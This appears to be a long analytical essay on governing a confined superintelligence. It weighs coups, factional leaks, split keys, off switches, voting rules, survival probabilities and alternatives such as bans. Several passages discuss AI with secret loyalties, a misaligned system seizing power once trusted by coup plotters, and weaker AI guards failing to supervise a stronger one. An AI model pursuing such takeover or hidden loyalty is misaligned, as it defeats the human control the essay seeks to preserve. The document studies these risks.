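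Forethought proposes putting several governments in charge. If four leaders would have to conspire, and each has a 20% chance of being willing, the chance that all four are willing is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. This calculation holds only if a plot needs all four leaders and their inclinations are independent. If one particular member can seize the system alone, the risk rises to 20%. The leaders' inclinations are also related, since the same event can influence all of them. If there is a 5% chance of a war or panic that would make every leader willing to impose authoritarian rule, the total risk is at least 5%, however many leaders share control.

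### Could a small group take over a country, or the world?

A coup normally needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn the government. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' jobs. It describes three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

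Confinement defends against some of this, because a boxed AI cannot patrol a capital or run a ministry, so plotters would still need human helpers. The AI could advise the plotters on whom to recruit and what to offer them, and it could design robots or simpler AI systems to replace people who refused. But somebody would have to build these, which would take time and might attract attention.

Plotters in a hurry would be tempted to let the AI do more of the work. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people attempting a coup with AI would also make it much easier for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. They would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. Capture could therefore lead to release within days, even if the plotters had meant to keep the system confined and obedient.

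If the AI did obey, the winners might gain more than one country, because Forethought expects that the project they controlled could become a world government. By default, the project's governing board would decide how its AI and every later system it built behaved. Forethought suggests that such a project might automate 99% of the economy and build an army very quickly. If it did, the board's voting rules would matter more than most countries' constitutions.

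Forethought treats this outcome as uncertain. Shortages and other bottlenecks might slow the AI's progress, and competitors might catch up. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for making chips, until the project gave them the model weights. Forethought also presents government control as desirable only for this scenario, and accepts that it might concentrate power more, because governments face fewer checks than companies.

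If a faction captured the AI, confinement would give everybody else more time to respond, because people would have to build the factories and weapons that the AI designed. But an authority that had stopped all rival projects would already be inspecting data centres around the world and punishing countries that cheated. The faction would inherit those powers too, and would need much less help from the AI to dominate other countries.

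Forethought would limit control of the project to democracies, partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or the armed forces. The figure was much lower, at 31%, in the countries most likely to join the project, but that still means nearly a third of the public there might not object in principle to such a government.

### Why a losing faction might let the system out

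A faction that is about to lose everything has a reason to stop anyone else from winning. It can leak a copy of the AI, so that the winner no longer has the only one, or release the AI in the hope that the result will be better than life under its enemies. The motive need not be spite; Theodore Hall, a wartime atomic spy, later said he had worried about the dangers of an American monopoly on the bomb.

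Suppose a faction values life under the winner at 10, a world in which many groups have the AI at 30, and a disaster that kills everyone at 0. If x is the chance that a leak leads to such a disaster, leaking is the better choice when 30(1 − x) > 10, or when x is below about 67%. A faction whose members expected to be shot would value life under the winner at close to 0, so it would accept almost any risk of disaster.

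Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to drive outside countries to drastic measures, including stealing the weights and attacking the project. People inside the authority would have the same motive and much better access. They might also have only a few hours to act, which would leave little time for them to have doubts or for others to change their minds.

The threat of a leak could keep the factions together for a while. If every faction could publish the AI, none would dare expel another. But each faction would need its own copy to make the threat believable, and every copy would be another target for thieves. The threat would also work only if the others believed somebody might carry it out, so the authority would rely on at least a few people willing to risk a catastrophe.

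An off switch gives a losing faction a safer way to deny the AI to its enemies. If, in the same example, the losers value a world where nobody has the AI at 25, they would prefer shutting it down to leaking it whenever a leak had more than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. The switch would have to disable the system permanently, or at least for years, because losers who expected the winner to restart it in a week would still want to leak it. Because shutdown is safer than a leak, there is a case for giving each major faction such a switch, even though it makes blackmail possible.

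### What have people learned from playing it out?

No government has faced this situation, so some researchers use tabletop exercises, in which people play the leaders of states and companies during an imagined AI crisis. The best-documented series is *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that the *Intelligence Rising* facilitators ran over four years.

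Races between the players made the imagined world less stable, and avoiding a catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements that then came under strain. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. This fits the theory fairly well, since the players' usual difficulty was keeping the agreements they had made.

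The games are weak evidence about a boxed AI, however. They were mostly about the race to build advanced AI and offered few lessons about how factions would share one that already existed. The findings come from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison of different rules. The designers also decided what the imagined technology could do. Players didn't risk prison for betraying an ally. With only 43 games, even a disaster that never happened in any of them could have a true rate as high as about 7% per game.

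A more useful exercise would give several teams joint control of a confined system and change one rule at a time. For example, only half the teams might be allowed to see every question the others asked. This would cost far less than building the real institution.

### Which safeguards would help?

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys | One faction copying or starting the system alone | A plot with enough keyholders, or a seizure while the model is running |
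| Rotation of guards and staff | Plots that need years of trust | Former staff who know how the system works |
| Mutual inspection | Secret questions and hidden preparations | A shift in power that everyone can see coming |
| Rules on permitted questions | Open requests for help against other members | Ordinary questions whose answers are also useful in a coup |
| The same answers for everyone | One faction pulling ahead | Leaks, because more people see each answer |
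| An off switch for each faction | Leaks by a faction that is losing | Blackmail, or plotters who disable the switches first |

Split keys are probably the best protection against a lone thief or a small conspiracy. They do little once the model is running, so the authority would also need guards from several factions in the room with the unlocked weights. By the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, three groups of guards would be better than two, as long as no group was stronger than the other two combined.

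Rotation makes it harder for guards to form the personal ties that a plot depends on, but it also increases the number of people who know something useful to a spy. If the authority employs 200 people with access and replaces them every two years, about 2,000 people will have held those jobs after twenty years. Rotation therefore suits armed guards, who don't need to know much about the AI, better than it suits engineers.

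Mutual inspection deals with Fearon's problem of secrecy. If every faction can read every question and answer, nobody can quietly prepare a winning plan. But factions can also fight when they know everything about one another. In the example of the generals and ministers, the generals attack because both sides know exactly what is about to happen. Inspection has to come with equal access, because otherwise the losing side merely learns exactly when it will decline.

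Rules about which questions members may ask would prevent the most obvious abuses. The authority could ban questions about defeating other members or winning elections, and require two opposing factions to approve anything about weapons or the police. But many dangerous questions look legitimate. A general could ask how an enemy might disable the capital's communications, supposedly to protect them, and use the answer in a coup. Reviewers from other factions are more likely than technical experts to notice this, because they know whom the general would like to remove.

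All of this takes money and attention for as long as the AI exists. Powell describes another cause of war, in which a state attacks because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. A faction could reach the same conclusion after twenty years of paying people to watch its partners. The authority could make that less likely by paying the inspectors from a common budget.

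Sending every answer to all factions at once would do the most to reduce the motive for a coup, because controlling access would no longer give anyone a private advantage. This would work best if each faction also had an off switch, so that one facing expulsion could shut the system down, which is less dangerous than leaking it. Both measures depend on no single member being able to take the building by force and run the machines without the others.

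In a project led by one country, that assumption is false, and the allies would have to rely on divisions within the leading country. The US counts as a single member in the coalition model, but its president, Congress, courts and armed forces can obstruct one another. If each of them had to take part before anyone could use the AI, a president who wanted to capture it would still need partners. The allies might therefore gain more from an American law that gave Congress and the courts their own keys than from a few extra votes on the project's board.

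## How long would it have to last, and how likely is that?

Separate keys for Congress and the courts might keep an authority intact for several years. That could be long enough to confine the AI until people can show that it is safe, but it is far too short to confine the AI permanently.

### A bridge or a permanent arrangement

Most proposals treat confinement as temporary. The one closest to a boxed AI is *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In its "Plan A", the US and China make a deal in 2029, let AI advance under joint inspection, and pause development in 2035, when systems are about as good as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres until 2040 and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains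 in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries pause before building a superintelligence because this kind of confinement wouldn't work on one.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is also meant to be temporary, but it might last for decades. It could end once safety researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, governments had strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project existed. Scher and colleagues think five years might be too short, and they admit that the halt may not last long enough. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

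Fewer people want a permanent arrangement. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre as someone who thinks humanity should never build AI above certain levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. In that case, their treaty would be a very long but temporary measure. None of these people proposes building a superintelligence and keeping it confined forever, as in Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario.

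How long confinement would have to last depends on what people do in the meantime. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising everyone's intelligence would be very unlikely even in sixty years. Safety research might go much faster, though perhaps not fast enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which the research needs 35.5 months and the leader's head start allows only 12.

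### What would end the bridge?

Finke looked at eight treaties on weapons and the environment, and none of them sets out criteria for ending the treaty because it has done its job. They mostly say how a dissatisfied country can leave. An agreement on AI would need something better, and each of the options he considers has a weakness:

| What ends the restrictions | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
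| A fixed date | Everyone can tell when it arrives | It may come before the AI is safe, and developers can prepare for it |
| Expert agreement or progress in safety research | It follows the actual risk most closely | Governments may disagree with the experts, or about what counts as progress |
| A period without AI accidents | Governments can measure it | A quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence, and someone could stage an accident |
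| A joint global project | It removes the pressure to race | A country whose membership is essential can hold out |
| Nothing | There is nothing to argue about | The restrictions may continue after the danger has passed |

Even a demanding safety test can miss weaknesses in an AI system. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

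He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This may be reasonable for a limit on training, but it is a poor default for a boxed superintelligence, because a disagreement about safety could end the confinement. It would be safer to keep the system confined until the members agreed to release it.

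### The arithmetic of lasting

Let p be the annual failure rate, the chance that an arrangement which has lasted until now breaks down within the next year. If p stays the same, the chance of lasting T years is (1 − p)^T:

| Annual failure rate | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
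| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

For confinement to have a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, the chance of failure each year must be about 0.2%, or one in 500. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it must be about one in ten million.

Release, leak, capture and rival projects all count towards p. If each had a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, p would be about 2%, and the authority's chance of lasting fifty years would be a little over one in three. To bring p down to 0.2%, the authority would have to cut the chance of each to about one in 2,000 a year.

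The arms treaties in Finke's survey give a very rough estimate of p. START and its successors lasted from 1991 to 2026, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from 1972 until the US withdrew in 2002, and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, from 1922 to 1936. That is three endings in 79 years, or 3.8% a year. Including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which are still in force, lowers the rate to 1.6%. At these rates, the chance of lasting fifty years would be between 14% and 45%. But five treaties are a tiny sample, and the lower rate is optimistic because it counts the years when the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention as years in which the treaty held.

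The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its view that even a well-run halt to AI development would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so". If that means an even chance of collapse in ten years, the annual chance of collapse, p, is about 7%, and the chance of lasting fifty years is about 3%.

These rates also affect how long an authority should try to wait. Suppose releasing the AI today would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, research halves that risk every five years, and any earlier breakdown is a catastrophe too. The chance of a good outcome after waiting T years is then:

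(1 − p)^T × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5^(T/5))

| Annual failure rate | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome | Chance if it waits 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 24 years | 94% | 90% |
| 1% | 13 years | 82% | 60% |
| 2% | 8 years | 74% | 36% |
| 5% | 3 years | 63% | 8% |

Releasing the AI immediately would give a 60% chance of a good outcome, so an authority with a 5% failure rate gains almost nothing by waiting. One with a lower failure rate should wait for decades. But an authority cannot measure its own failure rate, and its leaders will probably underestimate it.

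### Does failure become less likely with age?

An institution that survives its first years may have learned from near misses, trained its staff and persuaded its opponents to tolerate it. Its survival is also evidence that it was sound to begin with. If an authority's annual chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%, the initial estimate is 2.6%. After twenty years without a failure, the estimate should fall to 1.5%, even if the authority hasn't improved at all.

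But a rival's chances may improve over the same period. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreement between a leading country and one six months behind. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a cheat needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and the agreement becomes unsustainable once the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

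In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also do safety research and can verify each other's, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would by itself extend it from 18.9 months to 31.8. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last 60 months. Gan assumed the countries' gains and losses and a doubling of computing power every six months, so the exact figures mean little. An authority that also limited the supply of chips should have longer. But such an agreement probably does become harder to sustain over time, just as a fixed limit on compute weakens when algorithms improve. Alexander adds that a country might hide about 1.5% of its chips from inspectors. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them, so this risk would start small and grow.

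Whether p, the yearly chance that the authority fails, rises or falls over time can matter more than where it starts. If p is 5% in the first decade and halves every ten years, the authority has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 37% chance of lasting fifty. If p starts at only 0.5% but doubles every ten years, the chances are 95% and 20%. A short-term arrangement would do better with the low but rising p, while one meant to last for generations needs p to fall.

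For a boxed AI, the risk of capture might fall as the factions get used to sharing it. But the risk from rivals would probably rise unless the authority also controlled research. The second pattern therefore seems more likely, which favours a short bridge.

### The most optimistic person decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

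In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Even if they all want what is best for everyone and their judgements are right on average, the more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

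If each of N people has a chance e of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − e)^N. If ten people can each release the AI, and each has a 5% chance of error, the chance of a wrong release is about 40%.

A thoughtful holder could allow for this. If nine colleagues could have released the system and none has, that is a reason to doubt one's own judgement. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a person in a group of four should act only if the step looks nearly twice as good as it would need to look in a group of two. An authority can't count on everyone being so modest, however, so it should have them vote. The next table assumes nine voters, who each have a 5% chance of approving a dangerous release and a 20% chance of refusing a safe one:

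| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous AI | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 5 of 9 | About 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | About 1 in 870,000 | 9% |
| 9 of 9 | About 1 in 500 billion | 87% |

MacAskill's rule of six founders out of nine looks very good here. Under it, the chance of a wrong release is about one in a million, and the founders still approve a safe system nine times out of ten.

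One objection to such rules is that people who defy their colleagues are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the US, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider group of voters might have backed Ellsberg. With a boxed AI, the authority could also protect an employee who tells the public about its abuses while doing everything it can to stop one who tries to release the system.

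### One war scare

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the voters making their mistakes independently. If there were a 1% chance each year of a war scare that would persuade all nine to release a dangerous system, the risk of a wrong release would be about 1% a year, nearly nine thousand times the figure in the table. Requiring all nine votes instead of six would hardly reduce that risk, because the scare would persuade everyone.

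A shock like this would also limit how long the authority could last. If the chance of one is at least 1% a year, the authority has at most a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, however well it guards the building.

Making the voters' errors less alike, or slowing the decision, would help more. If the scare left each voter with an independent, even chance of approving release, six or more would do so about 25% of the time, and the annual risk would fall from 1% to 0.25%. Voters who relied on different intelligence services and scientific advisers might come closer to that independence. The authority could also require two votes six months apart. If only one scare in five lasted that long, the annual risk would be 0.2%, which gives about a 90% chance of lasting fifty years. But a government that expected to lose a war within weeks might ignore the waiting period.

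### Refusing a system that is safe

The opposite error is to keep a safe AI confined. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides when any one member can block a good decision. Their example is the UN Security Council, where five countries each have a veto. In the table above, giving all nine voters a veto would block a safe release 87% of the time.

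The authority can vote again next year, but that may not help much if the same people still have the same doubts. People also die during each year of delay, about 62 million by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day, although a confined AI that was good at medicine could prevent some of these deaths. Alexander points out that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible in the meantime. He expects the danger from AI to fall with time and these other dangers to grow until further delay does more harm than good, which he thinks will take decades rather than centuries.

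Permanent confinement would certainly lead to this error if the AI ever became safe to release. It makes sense only if people could never have good enough evidence of safety, or if they objected to a free superintelligence for some other reason.

### Could AI make the authority last?

The calculations so far assume that people run the authority. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could bring p very close to zero. They name four things that have brought down past governments or changed what they stood for: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion at home. A dominant world institution staffed by loyal AI could avoid all four. It would have no foreign enemies strong enough to threaten it, and its officials would not age or rebel.

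Such an institution would store its rules in AI systems able to apply them to new cases, and keep copies around the world. If each of nine copies had an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that most would be damaged is about 1 in 80 million. To keep its AI officials' goals from gradually changing, it would often reset the officials to a version it had tested, and put important decisions to fresh copies of the original. Loyal AI would watch anyone who might build weapons or a competing institution.

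This requires that people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the intended goals. It also requires that loyal AI can do every essential job, that the institution is economically and militarily dominant, and that most of the world's major powers support setting it up. Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing rules and defending a dominant institution are solid, but they are less sure about alignment.

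The institution wouldn't have to be this stable from the start. It could first work on lasting a few decades, then use that time to make itself last for centuries, so p would fall as the institution aged. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. The accumulation of yearly chances that makes an ordinary authority likely to fail would then also make an extremely stable one likely to arise, whether or not its rules are good.

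This plan depends most on an AI that can be trusted to enforce the rules. An authority that keeps its AI in a box because it doesn't trust it can't give it that job. Extra copies wouldn't help, because nine copies of an untrustworthy AI would all have the same flaw. And if people did learn to trust the AI enough to let it guard the world for a million years, they would no longer have the main reason for confining it.

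### Could a weaker AI do the guarding?

An authority might trust a weaker AI even if it didn't trust its superintelligence. Finnveden and colleagues say that their argument needs only AI of about human ability, and that systems well below that level in some areas might be enough. The Plan A scenario relies on a similar idea. AI systems from different companies and countries watch one another, and human monitors investigate anything suspicious. Around 2040, once people are very confident that these systems are safe, they give the systems the final say over things like nuclear missiles. Human leaders still make policy, but the AI would refuse to launch the missiles for someone attempting a coup. Alexander thinks people could then wait until 2100 for superintelligence if necessary, because the deal would no longer depend on fallible humans.

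A weaker AI would be better at watching people than at watching a superintelligence. It could compare chip sales with power records, or notice that a general had begun asking unusual questions. But Finnveden and colleagues expect even a loyal AI to have trouble supervising a much more capable one, because it may not understand what the other is doing. They suggest that a dominant institution might have to ban any AI more capable than the AIs it uses as guards. A boxed superintelligence would be more capable than its guards, so people couldn't rely on the weaker AI to judge whether the superintelligence was safe to release.

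The factions would also have to agree on whom the AI guards obeyed. Guards loyal to one leader would make capture easier, so each faction would need its own way to check that the guards followed the shared rules, and no faction could have the power to retrain them alone.

If this worked, it could make a bridge last considerably longer. In the earlier example, release, leak, capture and rival projects each had a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. If AI guards prevented three quarters of the leaks, captures and rival projects but did nothing about release, p would fall from about 2% to 0.9%. The chance of lasting ten years would rise from 82% to 92%, and of lasting fifty years from 37% to 64%. The chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about one in 6,500.

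## Would another arrangement do better?

Even with loyal AI guards, the authority in that example would probably not last a century. Governments could instead ban superintelligence for everyone, let several regulated companies build it, leave it to one company that anyone can invest in, or give many countries the power to switch it off. Each option reduces some of the four failures (release, leak, capture and rival projects) but makes others worse.

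### Ban it for everyone

A ban on building superintelligence would leave nothing to release, leak or capture, so the only remaining risk would be from rival projects. When each of the four failures had a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, an authority with a boxed AI had a 37% chance of lasting fifty years. A ban that faced only the 0.5% annual risk from rivals would have a 78% chance of lasting that long. The ban would do better than the box unless rivals became at least four times as likely to succeed.

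A ban might ease the pressure from rivals, because a government that obeys it gives up something no other government has either. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to a ban. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* similarly argues that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too.

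This reasoning works only if leaders believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A leader who thinks one could be confined has good reason to want it, which makes a ban harder to agree on. The enforcers of a ban would also have no superhuman adviser to help them find secret projects, and fewer inventions to offer in return for obedience. If a rival did build a superintelligence, nobody else would have an AI of similar power to help with the defence.

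Politicians in two countries proposed national bans on superintelligence in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back a similar bill, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

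According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This definition is a problem because some people would say that existing models already meet it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Chapter 8* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a prohibition needs definitions as crisp as possible. A limit on compute is much crisper, but it weakens as algorithms improve.

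The bill would also create an agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway. Until the system was destroyed, the agency would have custody of the kind of system it was meant to prevent. The countries that hold the smallpox virus have found reasons to keep it for more than thirty years, and an agency holding a superintelligence would have much stronger reasons to keep it.

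### Can one project be exempt?

MAGIC, the proposed world consortium, would ban advanced AI everywhere except in its own laboratory. Opponents of such an exemption say it undermines the ban. If nobody knows how to control a system, it is as dangerous in an official laboratory as in a company's. If the official laboratory knows how to control it, other countries will want to build their own. People may accept a ban that applies to everyone, but they are less likely to accept one imposed by a group that considers the technology too dangerous for anyone but itself.

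But the number of projects also matters. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, ten competing projects would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one, compared with 5% for a single project. A single project might also be more careful because nobody was racing it, but other governments would have to trust that it was.

Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has argued for both a consortium and a ban. In a 2023 paper on the proposed consortium, MAGIC, he, Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that "the aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". In *Taking control*, Miotti defended the consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. By June 2026 he was calling an international prohibition "the only solution" in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He argues there that no country has an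 interest in anyone, "including itself", building the technology. The essay does not mention the consortium or explain why he no longer asks for one.

The change may be smaller than it looks. MAGIC was supposed to stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan Miotti co-wrote, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build stable international institutions, and then develop the science for powerful AI under human control. One commenter saw the plan as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors. Miotti may still want such a project eventually but have decided that governments need to hear about the ban first.

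Supporters of an exempt project say that a ban gives up the AI's benefits along with its dangers, and that nobody can learn to control a superintelligence without studying one. Aguirre has a good answer to the first point. He would ban systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and develop "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these traits but could still speed up medicine and science. The ban would therefore give up only the benefits that no permitted tool could provide, though these might include some of the cures people want most.

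Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems. MAGIC would have started with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and made them safer before building anything more capable. But those lessons may not apply to a system far more capable than its makers, and at some point somebody has to build the first one. A cautious world would probably give that job to one project and have it keep the system confined. So a temporary ban may still end with a confined AI, only later and with better preparation.

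Finke counts Aguirre among the people who want permanent limits, but even Aguirre writes that humanity as a whole might eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. The project could also involve more than one laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising safety research could slow it down, and they mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, which would be harder to secure.

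### Many companies under ordinary law

Adam Thierer opposes central control altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials who owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical methods to support. He would address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The export controls of June 2026 partly support his case, since one department's hurried order took a defensive tool away from the government's own security staff.

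Competition is a strong protection against capture, because no faction can seize the only system. But it makes rival projects legal from the start, and it makes releases and leaks more likely. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance of a release or leak every year, there would be a 36% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 82% for a single holder with the same annual risk. Regulators would have to cut each company's risk to about 0.4% a year to match the single holder.

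Discovery through competition also depends on surviving the mistakes. When an airline or a software company fails, others learn from it and take its customers. Others might never get that chance after a failure with a superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the race while keeping several holders. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries during the delay. This reduces the risk of capture, but inspectors would have to watch every holder as closely as they would a single authority.

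### A company anyone can buy into

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests leaving AGI development to companies but selling their shares around the world. In one version, a single American firm, "AGI Corp", develops AGI while the US government hinders its competitors, for example by restricting their access to chips. Foreign governments can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US promises not to nationalise the firm but can still block products it considers unsafe. In another version, several such companies compete. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

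He argues that this would make capture harder because the company and the government could obstruct each other. Rich and powerful investors in many countries would lose money if anyone seized the firm, so they would defend its independence. Property law is also older and better tested than any institution people might invent for AGI.

The protection depends on who has the votes. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and shares in a special class, which could go to founders, carry 1,000 each. If founders held ten million special shares and the public held a billion ordinary ones, the founders would own 1% of the company but cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute both ownership and votes widely.

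He also claims the model would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American project, even if all Americans had equal influence over it. By the same method, MacAskill's nine-country project would score about 0.94 if only the founders voted and each country's citizens shared its votes equally.

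These differences are small, and owning shares does not necessarily give people influence. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. People without savings would depend on their governments or charities to buy shares for them.

The model's main weakness for keeping an AI boxed is the pressure to release it. A company's investors want it to sell more, and the same elites who protect the company from seizure could lobby against restrictions on its products. Bostrom intends the model mostly for the period before full superintelligence, when a company would have many products it could sell safely. A company would be a poor owner for a system if it had to refuse the system's most profitable use.

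### Sharing the off-switch

Any of these projects could run on computers that other countries can switch off. Bostrom's version works much like Petrie's expiring licences, except that the data centres need signed messages from only some of the countries to keep running, so only a large enough group of countries can stop the work. This is a more orderly form of the sabotage that supporters of AI deterrence expect states to threaten.

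The group's size is a trade-off. Suppose nine foreign countries hold keys, and each has an independent 5% chance every year of withholding its message for a bad reason. If the host government really did seize the project, each would have a 70% chance of being willing to act:

| Countries needed to stop the machines | Chance of a needless shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown after a real seizure |
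|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| 6 of 9 | About 1 in 870,000 | 73% |

Bostrom's example requires two-thirds of the countries, or six of the nine. Requiring three looks better on these numbers, because it prevents almost all needless shutdowns and still stops the project nearly every time it should. MacAskill's plan, in which any one founder can stop the project, would cause far more needless shutdowns for very little extra protection. The countries would not really decide independently, though, and a host that threatened all nine at once might frighten most of them.

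Shared switches do nothing about a copy running on ordinary chips, so they have to accompany another arrangement:

| Arrangement | Release | Leak | Capture | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Nothing to release | Research could leak, but there is no finished system | Someone could still seize the powers of enforcement | The main danger |
| Competing companies | Any company could do it, within the law | Many targets | Difficult unless one company pulls far ahead | Legal |
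| One open company | Investors push for it and the government can refuse | One company, possibly with sites in several countries | Harder if company and government check each other | Continue unless governments also ban them |
| Shared off-switches | May stop a release if people act in time | No help once a copy is on other chips | Makes a seizure less useful | Help only if rivals' chips have switches too |

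### What if the authority is the disaster?

An authority that can find and stop every rival project has powers a dictator would want. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian government able to last indefinitely would be a catastrophe comparable to the ones people usually worry about. Past totalitarian governments did not last, but revolts rarely ended them. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China changed after leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system, partly because freer neighbours were richer.

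A world government would have no neighbours, and new technology could help it watch its subjects and choose loyal successors. Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He raises this to 25% if the world comes under one government and lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall. These are only one economist's guesses, but the gap between the last two shows how much he thinks it matters that there are other countries to compare with.

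Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the opposing argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, governments could not have relied on deterrence or on most people being sensible, because a few people in any large population would have used one.

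Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point produce a "black ball", a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless there is much stronger policing and global governance. He does not claim to know this is true, and he accepts that the surveillance involved could also support a tyranny. But if a dangerous AI could one day run on a home computer, AI would be a fairly good example of a black ball.

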